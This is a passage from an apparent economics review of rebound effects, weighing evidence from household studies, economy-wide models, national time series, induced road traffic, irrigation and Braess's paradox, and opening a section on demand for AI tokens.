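In France and Japan, backfire appears under one assumption about spending but not the other. The largest reported rebounds, including 414% for Germany and 67,965% for Turkish coal, are hard to believe under either assumption. The German figure would mean that a euro of ordinary shopping takes roughly four times as much energy as a euro of household fuel and power.

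Some of the data behind these results also look wrong. The supplement lists the yearly electricity spending of all Mexican households as €7.8 million, or a few cents per person. Davis and colleagues' billing records cover about 26 million households. If each used 150 kilowatt-hours a month, the average among those replacing refrigerators, and paid Mexico's lowest tariff, the total would be more than $2 billion a year. The study shows how to trace spending across borders, but it is weak evidence that household backfire is common. Schütt and colleagues' average is more believable, though it also depends on the underlying studies' assumptions.

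### Possible biases in the estimates

Much of the evidence on driving comes from changes in fuel prices, because they are more common and easier to observe than changes in efficiency. In the simple theory, the two are interchangeable because drivers respond only to the cost per kilometre, but in practice a price rise also leads people to buy more efficient cars. Suppose a 1% rise in the cost per kilometre cuts driving by 0.2%, so true rebound is 20%. If a 1% rise in the petrol price also makes cars 0.3% more efficient, the cost per kilometre rises by only 0.7% and driving falls by 0.14%. Petrol use falls by 0.44%, because people drive less and their cars burn less per kilometre.

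Rebound would be 14% if measured by the response of driving to fuel prices, but 44% if measured by the response of petrol use. This helps explain why the choice of elasticity matters so much in the road-transport literature. Fuel prices can also mislead because a fall in the petrol price, unlike a more efficient car, costs the driver nothing, and because drivers may notice a price at the pump more readily than a gradual improvement in litres per kilometre.

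Self-selection tends to make rebound look larger. When Davis compared Bern households using only the machines they had bought themselves, the elasticity was 0.23, nearly four times the trial result. The 0.23 has a standard error of 0.18, so this comparison proves little by itself. But Davis also found that households with more laundry tended to own machines that were cheaper to run before the trial began, as one would expect if they had self-selected. Davis cites a similar result for cars, in which an elasticity of 0.20 fell to nearly zero after a correction for drivers' choice of vehicle.

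Publication bias could also inflate the averages. According to *Meta-regression analysis*, a guide to the method, economists often report results selectively. A researcher who finds that people drive less when driving gets cheaper may suspect a mistake and try another specification, but publish an equally mistaken rebound estimate of 40% because it looks normal. Averaging more studies doesn't remove this bias, but meta-analysts can check whether less precise studies report systematically larger effects and adjust the average if they do.

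Self-selection and selective reporting make rebound look too large, while short studies and samples from rich countries make it look too small. For a single service in a rich country, the better studies mostly put direct rebound well below 50%, and none of the field trials shows clear backfire. There is less evidence from poorer households, and it does not rule out larger effects.

### Why household data miss market-wide effects

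A household study compares people who received an efficient product with people who did not, or with themselves at an earlier date. It can detect only effects that differ between the two groups or dates. If efficient appliances reduce demand for electricity and its price falls, everyone on the grid has a reason to use more, including the control group. The extra use then counts as part of the background trend and is subtracted.

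The Mexican programme illustrates how large an effect could go undetected in this way. If 1.9 million households each save 11 kilowatt-hours a month, together they save about 21 million. Suppose this lower demand made electricity slightly cheaper, and all 26 million households on the grid used one extra kilowatt-hour a month as a result. That would add 26 million kilowatt-hours, more than cancelling the saving. But because participants and their neighbours would have increased their use equally, the study would still report a saving of 11 kilowatt-hours per participant. Mexico's regulated tariffs make this response unlikely, but the same arithmetic applies wherever prices respond to demand.

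Studies of existing owners also miss first-time buyers. A family may buy its first air conditioner because efficient models are cheap to run, but a study of families replacing old ones would not include that family. Such studies also miss second-hand sales. Davis and colleagues note that, without the programme, many of the old Mexican appliances would have gone to other households. Destroying them saved electricity that does not show up in the participants' bills.

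Input-output tables include many more industries, but they only show how much energy it takes to supply a given set of purchases at existing prices, with every industry using inputs in fixed proportions. An economy-wide estimate also has to account for how factories respond when energy gets cheaper and whether higher profits attract investment.

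## Economy-wide models and national time series

Economists estimate economy-wide rebound in two main ways. Some model a whole economy, raise its energy productivity, and compare energy use with and without the change. Others search national statistics for falls in energy use that growth and prices don't explain, then track energy use over the next few years. Estimated rebound averages a little over 50% in the models and is near 100% in the best-known statistical studies.

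### How a model produces a rebound figure

A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model is a general equilibrium model that economists fit to a real economy and solve numerically. They start with a social accounting matrix, a table of what industries, households and government paid one another in a single year. They then add equations for how buyers respond to prices. A steel firm in the model might combine capital with labour, then combine the result with energy, and each step has its own elasticity of substitution. Finally, the economists set the remaining parameters so the model reproduces that year's accounts exactly.

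Modelers estimate rebound by rerunning an economy-wide model with more productive energy, often by 5% or 10% and usually at no cost. Suppose a country uses 1,000 petajoules of energy a year, of which its factories use 400. If each unit of energy does 5% more work in the factories, they can make the same products with 381 petajoules, so the potential saving is 19. Modelers then solve for the new prices and wages at which supply equals demand in every market. Factory goods get cheaper and households buy more of them, wages shift, and power stations sell less. If national energy use ends up at 992 petajoules, the actual saving is 8, and rebound is 1 − 8/19, or 58%.

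This comparison is clean because nothing else differs between the two runs, but modellers can't infer from one year's accounts how firms would respond to different prices. If energy makes up 10% of a firm's costs, a modeller can set the elasticity of substitution at 0.3 or 0.9 and reproduce the accounts perfectly either way. But by the short-run version of Saunders's formula, rebound would be 33% with the lower figure and 100% with the higher one. Modellers therefore have to take the elasticity from other research. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, call that research contradictory and find only a tenuous link between its estimates and the values in the models.

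### What the models find

Brockway and colleagues reviewed 21 CGE studies. Long-run rebound averaged 58%, with a median of 55%, and 13 of the studies estimated it at about 50% or more. Efficiency gains by households led to about as much rebound as efficiency gains by producers. (The review reports an average of 65% for producers, but the results it lists average about 59%, against 55% for households.) The table shows some of the individual results, with the range each study obtained by varying its assumptions.

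| Where efficiency improves | Main estimate | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| All producers, Italy | 21% | 5% to 210% |
| All producers, UK | 27–31% | 12% to 67% |
| Household transport, Germany | 49% | −5% to 49% |
| All producers, Sweden | 73% | 41% to 81% |
| Producers outside the energy sector, worldwide | 76% | 21% to 76% |
| All producers, Spain | 87% | 15% to 230% |
| All producers, Scotland | 131–134% | 35% to 250% |

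The ranges for Italy and Spain run from a small rebound to a large backfire, so the main estimates depend heavily on the modellers' choices. In the British model, rebound for electricity is 21% if labour supply is fixed and 47% if people work more when wages rise.

Some of the variation reflects real differences between economies. Scotland exports a lot of electricity to England and Wales, whereas the UK as a whole exports little. Cheaper production in Scotland therefore leads to many more sales, and Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the Scottish and UK results to this. Some of Scotland's extra generation presumably replaces generation in England, which a model of Scotland alone leaves out. A global model of efficiency gains in German industry shows a similar effect. German firms become more competitive and take business from foreign ones. This cuts energy use abroad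 by more than higher German incomes raise it through imports, so global rebound is smaller than rebound inside Germany.

Most of the studies share two simplifications that push the results in opposite directions. Only one of the 21 includes the capital cost of the improvement in its main results. The others treat the improvement as free, so they may overstate rebound from a costly regulation, for the reason Fullerton and Ta gave. All 21 also assume that the improvement saves only energy. A new furnace that saves labour too would raise output by more and probably increase rebound.

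Energy rebound can also differ from carbon rebound. One Scandinavian study found that household efficiency gains led to an energy rebound of about 40% but a carbon rebound of more than 100%. Electricity there comes from low-carbon sources, so using less of it avoids few emissions, and the extra activity elsewhere in the economy adds more than this saves.

### Other methods in the review

Brockway and colleagues also reviewed 12 studies that used other methods, and report an average of 71%. They count ten of the 12 at about 50% or more, but that is too many, because three of the studies report 38%, 40% and 30–40%. A fourth, which covers 55 countries, reports 90% in the short run but −36% in the long run. The average is 71% only if one uses that study's short-run figure, and would be about 60% with the long-run figure.

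Neither figure from the 55-country study is very reliable. Like many driving studies, it infers the long-run effect from how strongly one period's energy use depends on the last. Stern points out that the study's estimate of this dependence is 0.923, which makes the long-run effect 13 times the short-run one. If even 8% of the potential saving appears in the short run, the long-run saving exceeds the full potential saving, which is negative rebound.

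Four of the 12 studies use growth accounting, which divides economic growth into the part from additional inputs and the part from higher productivity. They treat the fall in energy use per unit of output as the efficiency gain, and the energy needed for productivity-driven growth as the rebound. They estimate rebounds of 30% to 77%. Stern objects that energy use per unit of output already includes most of the rebound, because firms that find energy services cheaper use more of them for each unit they produce.

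The earlier example from Saunders's model shows how large the error can be. In that example, a 1% efficiency gain lowers energy use per unit of output by only 0.3% and raises overall productivity by 0.1%. Growth accounting would treat the 0.3% as the whole efficiency gain and divide 0.1 by 0.3, giving a rebound of 33% instead of the model's short-run figure of 78%. Brockway and colleagues agree that growth-accounting studies almost certainly underestimate rebound.

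The review concludes that economy-wide rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings. This is a fair description of the typical estimate, but the 21 models behind it use similar equations and borrowed elasticities, so their results aren't independent measurements. If modellers tend to assume too much substitution, adding more of their studies won't correct the average.

Even so, a rebound of this size would undermine many forecasts. Brockway and colleagues compared scenarios for world energy use from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Energy Agency and others. In 9 of 15 scenarios, energy use per dollar of world output falls by more than 2.4% every year from 2020 to 2030, double the average rate since 1971. The models behind these scenarios leave out most of the ways rebound can occur. Some start with an assumed path for energy demand and adjust the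 efficiency parameters until the model matches it, so nobody can use them to estimate how an efficiency gain would affect demand. The International Energy Agency's 2012 outlook assumed an economy-wide rebound of 10%, but later editions don't mention the assumption.

### Following a shock through national statistics

Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019), in *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions*, tried to avoid borrowed elasticities. They used American data on energy use, the price of energy and gross domestic product (GDP). Their model, a vector autoregression, predicts each variable from the values of all three over the previous three months or quarters. The forecast error for energy use, for example, is the amount by which actual use was higher or lower than predicted.

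A forecast error can have several causes. An unexpected boom may raise energy use and GDP in the same month, and a jump in the oil price may lower both. Bruns and colleagues therefore treat the forecast errors as mixtures of three independent shocks. In symbols, u = Bε, where u is the three forecast errors, ε is the three shocks, and B is a table of nine numbers giving the immediate effect of each shock on each variable.

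The variances and covariances of the errors supply only six equations for these nine unknowns. Economists usually get the missing three from theoretical assumptions, such as that only new technology can affect productivity permanently. Bruns and colleagues rejected that approach because the method should leave open the possibility of 100% rebound, in which case a new technology has no permanent effect on energy use. They instead used independent component analysis, a machine-learning technique that finds the mixture whose underlying shocks are as independent of one another as possible. It works only if at most one of the shocks follows a normal distribution, because independent normal shocks can be recombined in many ways that fit the data equally well.

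The technique separates the shocks but doesn't reveal what they are. Bruns and colleagues gave the name "energy efficiency shock" to the one with the largest immediate effect on energy use. They treat its initial effect as the potential saving and whatever is left of it i months later as the actual saving:

R(i) = 1 − (change in energy use after i months / initial change in energy use)

In the monthly data, a typical efficiency shock lowers energy use by 1.68% at first. After a year, energy use is about 0.37% below what it would have been without the shock, so rebound is 78%. After four years, the saving is gone. The table gives the estimates from the first of four versions of the method, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

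| American data | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 1992–2016 | 78% (61–88) | 94% (76–104) | 101% (91–110) | 101% (95–108) |
| Quarterly, 1973–2016 | 61% (34–68) | 90% (57–103) | 116% (81–138) | 123% (94–147) |
| Quarterly, 1992–2016 | 58% (35–81) | 91% (58–120) | 109% (80–135) | 107% (87–130) |

The other versions give similar results. Across all four, rebound after four years is 99–101% in the monthly data and 101–117% in the quarterly data. Adding industrial production and the fuel mix to the model gives 93–116%, though some intervals become very wide, and one runs from 31% to 146%. The intervals also aren't always reliable. In one version, the one-year estimate of 77% falls outside its own interval of 85–93%.

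American energy use per dollar of output has fallen for decades. Bruns and colleagues explain that this is compatible with a rebound of 100%, in which efficiency gains save no energy in the long run, because other kinds of growth can account for the fall. In their model, an ordinary GDP shock raises output by much more than it raises energy use, which can lower energy use per dollar.

Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?*, applied the method to France, Germany, Italy and the UK as well as the United States. The European data run from January 2008 to September 2019 (141 months), and the main analysis covers only fossil fuels. Because a three-variable model could easily leave out something important, they added two factors that summarize another 41 to 56 economic series for each country, including exchange rates, producer prices and job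 vacancies. The two factors capture 46–63% of the variation in these series.

After two years, estimated rebound was between 78% and 101% in all five countries, and every 90% interval included 100%. The extra factors made little difference. Similar results in countries with such different industries and energy supplies make it less likely that the American finding is a fluke, but they do not rule out a flaw in the method, which would affect all five countries alike.

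### Whether the shocks are efficiency gains

The data don't measure efficiency directly, so both studies infer an improvement whenever energy use falls by more than the other variables can explain. Based on the effects that Bruns and colleagues report, the "efficiency shock" accounts for about 94% of the forecast error variance of energy use in the monthly US model. The shock is therefore nearly the same as any unexpected change in energy use.

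The size of the shocks is a reason to doubt that they reflect efficiency gains. In Berner and colleagues' results, a typical shock cuts energy use in a single month by 3.4% in Germany and 5.3% in France. New technology doesn't make a country 5% more efficient in a month, but a mild winter, a strike, a refinery shutdown or an error in the fuel statistics could plausibly lower recorded energy use by that much. Seasonal adjustment doesn't remove the effect of an unusually mild winter, because it corrects only for the normal differences between months.

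Most such events are temporary, and the formula for R counts their disappearance as rebound. Suppose a disturbance unrelated to efficiency lowers energy use, and its effect fades by 10% a month. The formula would give a rebound of 72% after one year and 92% after two, close to the American monthly estimates of 78% and 94%.

A related mathematical problem arises at long horizons. A vector autoregression is "stable" if its coefficients bring every variable back to its normal path after a shock, so measured rebound in a stable model must eventually approach 100%, whatever caused the shock.

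Some of the evidence favours the efficiency interpretation. The savings in these studies take a year or more to fade, much longer than a mild month, so weather can't be the whole explanation. In the American model, GDP shocks affect energy use for much longer than efficiency shocks do, which suggests that the model can show a lasting effect when there is one. Energy prices also dip and GDP rises after an efficiency shock, as theory predicts, but this gives little support because the GDP effect and most of the price effect are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

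Berner and colleagues' tests also could not rule out more than one normally distributed shock, although their method allows at most one. This probably matters less than it sounds, because a much simpler way of separating the shocks gave similar rebound estimates. If one shock dominates energy use, the result doesn't depend much on how researchers separate it from the others. The larger uncertainty is what that shock represents.

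Bruns and colleagues also discuss the error caused by immediate rebound. A carmaker might put a more efficient engine into a heavier car, so that part of the potential saving never appears in the data. If the observed shock is only three quarters of the true efficiency gain, a true rebound of 50% is estimated as 33%, and a true rebound of 125% as 133%. At exactly 100% there is no error. The method also misses efficiency gains that accompany labour-saving inventions, because it classes these gains as GDP shocks.

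Together, the two studies are good evidence that unexplained falls in national energy use usually don't last, but much weaker evidence that the savings from better technology don't last.

### How much depends on the method

*Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects*, a review for the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), shows how far estimates differ by method even within one part of the economy. A team from Cambridge Econometrics and the universities of Cambridge and Leeds wrote the review, which is dated December 2024 but was published in 2026. The team found 17 studies of rebound from energy efficiency in industry, all of which reported a positive rebound.

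| Method | Rebound from industrial energy efficiency |
|---|---|
| General equilibrium models | 18% to 134% |
| Macroeconometric models | 1% to 25% |
| Econometric analyses | 20% to over 200% |

A macroeconometric model also represents a whole economy, but economists estimate its equations from past data and do not require every market to clear. Econometric analyses estimate rebound directly from data, often on individual firms. DESNZ identifies methodology as the main reason estimates vary. The methods differ in the kinds of rebound they cover, their assumptions, and how far they allow for effects on supply as well as demand.

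The highest macroeconometric estimate, 25%, is not far above the lowest from the other two methods. The macroeconometric studies alone imply that industrial efficiency saves at least three quarters of the energy engineers expect, while the others leave room for doubt that it saves any. The studies cover different countries, sectors and periods, so method is unlikely to explain the whole gap. There are also few studies, and only five deal with the UK, four of them from 2007–2012.

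The role of energy-intensive industries is uncertain. Brockway and colleagues found that rebound tends to be larger when the efficiency gain occurs in such industries, as one would expect where energy is a large share of costs, but DESNZ found only limited evidence of this. DESNZ also found little difference between rebound within an industrial sector and rebound across the economy. This suggests that most of the response takes place inside industry, which DESNZ presents as a hypothesis for further research. If so, a study of the whole sector would capture most of the rebound, though a study of a single factory might still miss it.

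### The dispute over 60% and 100%

*The rebound effect is overplayed* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2013), a comment in *Nature*, is the best-known case for a modest effect. It puts the behavioural response at 5–30% of the intended savings and the total, including macroeconomic effects, at no more than 60%. It concludes that rebound is real but too small to derail efficiency policy, and that the subject has become "a distraction".

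According to Stern, the 60% ceiling is based on two papers by the economist Terry Barker and co-authors. One used a macroeconometric model with 20 world regions and 41 industries to study efficiency policies recommended by the International Energy Agency. It estimated rebound at about 50% by 2030, mostly because of higher output. Barker and co-authors assumed the direct rebound and used the model to estimate the rest. Their result is a serious estimate, but two papers from one research group can't establish a maximum, especially when several other models give higher figures.

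Brockway and colleagues cite the same 50% estimate as support for the view that rebound is large, and they give it particular weight because it concerns actual policies rather than an invention that costs nothing. A ceiling of 60% and a typical value of "more than half" are compatible, so the two camps disagree more about how to describe this part of the evidence than about the evidence itself. A policy with a 55% rebound still achieves 45% of its expected saving, which may be well worth having.

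Estimates near 100% are more sharply disputed. Stern thinks recent general equilibrium research suggests a rebound of about this size, but says more work is needed to confirm or refute it. The two main estimates in Stern's 2020 review are 100%, from Bruns and colleagues, and 102%, from Rausch and Schwerin. Stern calls the second "probably the most credible to date", although the model's structure guarantees that cheaper machines raise energy use. Stern also concedes that it is easy to question whether either study has identified an efficiency improvement. Stern co-wrote both time-series papers, so their agreement with the review is not independent confirmation.

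Historical comparisons give the high estimates some support. Stern cites research showing that developing countries use about as much energy per dollar of output as rich countries did at the same income, although many products on sale today are far more efficient. Another study found that spending on lighting stayed at a constant share of GDP for three centuries while lamps became much more efficient. If people's demand for light grows in step with their income, and efficiency alone explains why light became cheaper, direct rebound in lighting was 100%. But rising incomes may also have shifted people towards energy-intensive goods for reasons unrelated to efficiency. One model that Stern discusses allows for this and attributes a rebound of 50% to efficiency and the rest of the gap to income.

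Much of the dispute is about how easily producers can replace other inputs with energy. In their later article, Gillingham and colleagues argued that substitution is limited, and that the effects of growth on rebound are therefore small. The Breakthrough Institute's *E2e Scholars Acknowledge the Importance of Rebound* objects that researchers who take this view overlook industry and commerce, where producers can switch between inputs and where productivity gains matter most. The institute is an advocacy group, but the DESNZ figures support its point about industry, where some estimates are far above those for household appliances or cars.

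In Lemoine's model of the American economy, an efficiency gain across all sectors produces a 38% rebound. This result depends heavily on the model's elasticities of substitution, which average 0.33. Stern notes that the research behind these elasticities didn't use methods designed for long-run relationships. If firms can substitute more easily over decades than the elasticities imply, rebound would be higher. Stern's objection doesn't show that they can, and the uncertainty affects Lemoine's 38% as much as the higher figures from other models.

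The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Stern's review covers only technology that reduces costs, as do most of the models, whereas Barker and co-authors included the investment that efficiency policies require. A cheap invention could have a rebound near 100% while a costly standard has one of 50% or less. Bruns and colleagues point out that if rebound takes four years to reach 100%, the energy saved in the meantime still reduces cumulative emissions.

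Nearly all of these studies find that rebound is positive, and most find that it is larger than the direct response of households and drivers. Their estimates differ on how much of the expected saving remains. For an improvement that should cut energy use by 10%, the macroeconometric studies of industry imply an actual cut of 7.5% or more, the average CGE model implies about 4%, and the time-series studies imply almost nothing after a few years. Forecasts that ignore rebound are therefore hard to defend, but the evidence doesn't show that backfire is the normal outcome for a whole economy.

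More runs of the same models are unlikely to settle the question, because CGE modellers choose the efficiency gain themselves and time-series researchers infer it from a fall in energy use. A stronger test would start with an efficiency gain that researchers can date and measure separately from the demand that follows it.

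## Natural experiments with roads, irrigation and route planning

Roads come close to providing a test of rebound effects, because researchers can count lanes without knowing how much traffic uses them. A new lane works like an efficiency gain because it lets the same number of cars travel with less delay. If people then drive more, some of the delay returns.

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, studied interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They estimated ρ, the percentage change in kilometres driven on these highways when their total lane length, R, grows by 1%. Traffic is then proportional to R^ρ, and traffic per lane to R^(ρ − 1). The equation for energy use in the simple theory has the same form, h^(e − 1), so ρ corresponds to rebound. Drivers get the full relief from added lanes if ρ is 0, but each lane ends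 up as busy as before if ρ is 1.

Comparing cities directly could mislead, because governments may build roads where traffic is growing, or in declining cities that need help. Duranton and Turner therefore looked for differences in road supply that had nothing to do with current demand. They used three old maps, which show the 1947 plan for the interstate system, the railways of 1898, and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Many modern highways follow these routes, but a railway company in 1898 could hardly have foreseen how much people would drive a century later. After controlling for population and geography, Duranton and Turner used only the part of each city's highway supply that the maps predict. The method would fail if the old routes affected traffic other than through highways, for instance by turning a city into a freight hub.

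The preferred estimate of ρ is 1.03, so 10% more highway leads to about 10% more traffic. The standard error is 0.11, so the estimate is consistent with a modest fall or rise in traffic per lane. Tracking changes within cities over time gives an estimate of 1.00. Using each map alone gives 1.10 for the highway plan, 1.03 for the railways and 0.75 for the expeditions.

Duranton and Turner also estimated where the extra traffic came from. Lorries account for 19–29% of it, more driving by households for 9–39%, and people moving to the city for 5–21%. Traffic diverted from other roads makes up at most 10%, so most of the increase is new driving. The traffic response is much larger than the fuel rebound among drivers, partly because it includes freight and migration.

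### Why traffic fills new roads

The Lewis–Mogridge position, named after the transport researchers David Lewis and Martin Mogridge, holds that traffic expands to fill the available road space, sometimes within weeks. A faster road attracts people who used to take other routes, travel at other hours or go by train.

In the Downs–Thomson paradox, widening a road can make everyone's journey slower, whether by car or train. Where commuters can choose between the two, they switch until both take about the same time from door to door, so the speed of the train determines the speed of the road. A wider road draws passengers away from the railway. If the railway then runs fewer trains because it has lost fares, the train journey takes longer, and people keep switching to cars until the drive takes just as long. Anthony Downs thought the paradox applied only where the vast majority of peak-hour commuters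 use trains with their own tracks, as in central London.

Duranton and Turner found a related result in American cities, although these are very different. Cities with more buses had no less traffic, as one would expect if new drivers replace those who switch to the bus.

### Challenges to the one-for-one result

Anas (2024), in *"Downs's Law" under the lens of theory*, objects that Duranton and Turner measured traffic per lane, whereas congestion normally means delay. In models that allow rents, incomes and population to change, Anas proves that extra capacity reduces delay even in the long run. The intuition is that people make extra trips because driving has become quicker, so they would have no reason to make them if the added traffic used up the whole gain in speed.

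Six years of data from the Netherlands support this view. Ossokina, van Ommeren and van Mourik (2023), in *Do highway widenings reduce congestion?*, used data from detectors in the road surface and found substantial time savings despite strong growth in traffic. The benefits over those six years covered 40% of the construction costs. Six years may be too short for people to move house or for developers to build new suburbs, so some of the savings could still disappear.

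Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández and Sanchis-Guarner (2024), in *Highway traffic in Britain*, also reach an optimistic conclusion, that driving did not become more costly, but their evidence is weaker. They reason that if population and jobs grow more slowly than road capacity, traffic will too. Between 2001 and 2020, population and employment in Britain did rise less than in proportion to road capacity, but by their own estimates traffic rose more than in proportion.

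Amedi (2026), in *Who Drives the Fundamental Law of Road Congestion?*, suggests a way to reconcile Anas's theory with the American result. Anas's models leave out the decision to buy a car. In Amedi's model, owning a car costs a fixed amount and some households are undecided about buying one. When a new road makes driving quicker, more of them buy cars until driving is no more attractive than before. Traffic then grows in proportion to capacity, although existing owners drive no further. Once everyone has a car, extra traffic can come only from longer or more frequent trips, and ρ is below 1.

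Amedi tested this with records of 3.2 million Israeli adults. Between 2015 and 2019, a 10% increase in road capacity led urban residents to drive about 7.5% more, but had no detectable effect elsewhere. About three quarters of the urban increase came from extra cars, mostly second cars for young low- to middle-income families. This fits the earlier argument about saturated demand for air conditioning.

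The Israeli estimate has its own limitations. Planners did not place the roads at random, and Amedi relied on statistical controls rather than old maps. Adjusting for unmeasured differences between neighbourhoods lowers the elasticity from 0.75 to 0.66. The estimate also covers only residents' driving, so it leaves out most of the freight that contributed to the American result.

Amedi expects that repeating Duranton and Turner's American study with recent data would give an elasticity below 1, because the United States had 913 vehicles per 1,000 people in 2023, up from 795 in 2003. Duranton and Turner's estimates for separate years fall from 1.18 in 1983 to 0.93 in 2003, but the decline is not statistically significant. The evidence for substantial induced traffic in congested areas is strong. Whether this traffic cancels all of the congestion relief probably depends on how many people are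 still deciding whether to drive.

### Irrigation and the water that returns

Irrigation adds a complication, because some of the water a farm "wastes" supplies other users. Suppose a farm takes 100 units of water from a river. Its crops consume 60, which pass into the air through their leaves. The other 40 run off the field or seep into the ground and eventually return to the river, where farms and wetlands downstream use them. An engineer would rate this system as 60% efficient.

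The farmer then installs equipment that delivers 90% of the water to the crops. The table shows what could happen next.

| Equipment and use | Taken from the river | Consumed by crops | Returned to the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old equipment | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| New equipment, same crops | 67 | 60 | 7 |
| New equipment, same intake, more crops | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| New equipment, intake limited to 80 | 80 | 72 | 8 |

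If the farmer grows the same crops, the farm's meter shows a saving of 33 units. But 33 fewer units return, so the river below the farm carries no more water than before. This is not a rebound effect, because the farmer hasn't used the new equipment to grow anything extra. The potential saving for the river was zero from the start, and the engineer measured it in the wrong place. (A real saving is possible where the wasted water would have evaporated from the soil or drained into the sea.)

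Many farmers would use the "saved" water to irrigate more land or grow crops that need more water. In the third row, the farm takes no more water than it used to, so a regulator who looked only at its intake would see no change, but its crops consume 50% more and the river loses 30 extra units.

Grafton, Williams and colleagues (2018) conclude in *The paradox of irrigation efficiency* that higher efficiency rarely makes more water available to the public. They say governments have typically overlooked both the water that returns to the river basin and the way farmers respond to subsidies for better equipment. In *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency*, three of them describe how streams shrink and less water refills the aquifers as a result, which can be very costly for other users.

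Farmers in western Kansas pump groundwater to centre pivots, long sprinkler arms that rotate around a fixed point. Many switched, with help from state and federal subsidies, to nozzles that hang close to the crops so that less water evaporates or blows away. Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014), in *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?*, found that the switch increased pumping, partly because farmers changed which crops they grew. Lin had called such programmes "a well-intentioned policy gone awry" in an earlier article, *Paradox on the plains* (2013).

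The Kansas result is an increase in pumping, so water returning to the ground can't explain it. If less of the pumped water seeped back, the aquifer lost even more than the increase in pumping suggests. However, farmers chose whether to convert, so self-selection could bias the estimate, as it can bias estimates for washing machines.

Kansas has since tried limiting water use directly. The first local scheme began in part of Sheridan County in December 2012, according to a presentation on AgManager.info, Kansas State University's farm management website. It allowed farmers 55 inches of water per acre over five years, about 20% less than they had used before. Groundwater use fell by 34%, more than the limit required, so rainfall or crop prices may have contributed.

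A limit stops farmers from pumping more when irrigation becomes more efficient, but it can still fail if it covers only the water they take. In the last row of the table, the farm takes 20% less water than it did with the old equipment, yet its crops consume 20% more. Grafton and colleagues therefore call for a cap on extraction and accounts of where the water goes across the whole basin.

### How faster routes can lengthen every journey

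Navigation software can slow traffic even when nobody makes an extra trip. Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can lengthen everyone's journey. A navigation app can have the same effect by directing drivers to a road that few knew about.

Suppose 3,000 people drive from a suburb to a city each morning. The northern route crosses a narrow bridge and then follows a motorway. The southern route follows a different motorway and then crosses a second narrow bridge. Each motorway takes 40 minutes however many cars use it. Each bridge takes N/100 minutes, where N is the number of cars crossing it. The drivers split evenly between the routes, so each bridge takes 15 minutes and every trip takes 55 minutes.

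A 5-minute side street connects the far end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one. The first driver to find it can cross both bridges and skip both motorways, arriving after 15 + 5 + 15 = 35 minutes. An app that looks for each driver's fastest route will recommend the side street to everyone. Each bridge then carries all 3,000 cars and takes 30 minutes to cross, so the journey takes 30 + 5 + 30 = 65 minutes.

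| Situation | Drivers using the side street | Their journey | Everyone else's journey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the side street | 0 | – | 55 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Each driver takes the fastest route | 3,000 | 65 minutes | – | 65 minutes |
| Lowest total travel time | 500 | 40 minutes | 57.5 minutes | 54.6 minutes |

No driver can save time by ignoring the app, because a driver who returned to a motorway would take 70 minutes. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by changing only their own choice. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) compares Braess's network to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The "price of anarchy" is the total travel time in equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total,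 which is about 1.19 in this example.

The cause is a congestion externality. Each extra car on a bridge delays every other car on it by 0.6 seconds. The first driver to take the side street saves 20 minutes and delays the others by a total of 15 minutes, so the detour is worthwhile overall. The last driver to switch saves only 5 minutes and delays the others by a total of 30. The app's estimate for each driver is correct, but it leaves out the delay that driver causes for others.

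Braess's calculation assumes steady traffic that spreads across the network instantly. Zhuang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The Braess's Paradox in Dynamic Traffic*, dropped that assumption and simulated individual vehicles on a small grid with stop signs at every junction. Adding a path made the average journey longer without increasing the number of vehicles the network could handle. When they made the new path more attractive to drivers, fewer vehicles got through.

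This evidence concerns an added road rather than an app. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* addresses information directly and derives a network in which live traffic reports raise total travel costs. Neither result shows how often this happens in real cities, where an app can also save time by directing drivers around an accident. The effect depends on the road layout and the number of cars.

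### Telling the mechanisms apart

Duranton and Turner set Braess's paradox aside as a "pathological" case. In their account, a new road makes driving faster at any given level of traffic, and congestion returns only because people drive more. In Braess's network, the number of trips stays at 3,000 and the delay comes from interference between drivers, so an analyst who tested for rebound by counting trips would miss it.

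Measuring use can also mislead for irrigation, because a farm may take in the same amount of water or less while the river loses more. Researchers need to know how much water the crops consume and whether the farmer is irrigating more land to separate mismeasured savings from induced demand. These two effects often occur together, since equipment that reduces run-off also makes it cheaper to water another field.

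The distinction matters for policy because a limit on total use would stop Kansas farmers from pumping more but wouldn't help the 3,000 commuters, who aren't making extra trips. They need to be spread differently across the routes. Total travel time is lowest when 500 of them use the side street, and a toll there that drivers considered equivalent to 17.5 minutes would produce that split. An app could aim for the same split without a toll, but it would have to send the other 2,500 drivers on journeys 17.5 minutes longer, and each of them could save that time by switching to a competing app.

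## AI markets: price cuts, usage and projected energy use

Demand for AI models is unusually easy to observe. Software developers pay AI companies by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, and can often switch models by changing a line of code. Price cuts take effect on a known date, and some marketplaces publish how many tokens each model processes per day. Economists rarely have such good data for boilers or cars, although token counts don't measure the electricity used per token.

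Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. Its customers are mostly app developers and start-ups. They probably respond to token prices more than large companies do, and certainly more than people with flat-rate chatbot subscriptions.

### Price differences for the same model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Any company with enough chips can then host such an "open" model and set its own price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the price differences between hosts to estimate how demand responds to price. Because every host offers the same model, a lower price doesn't mean a worse model.

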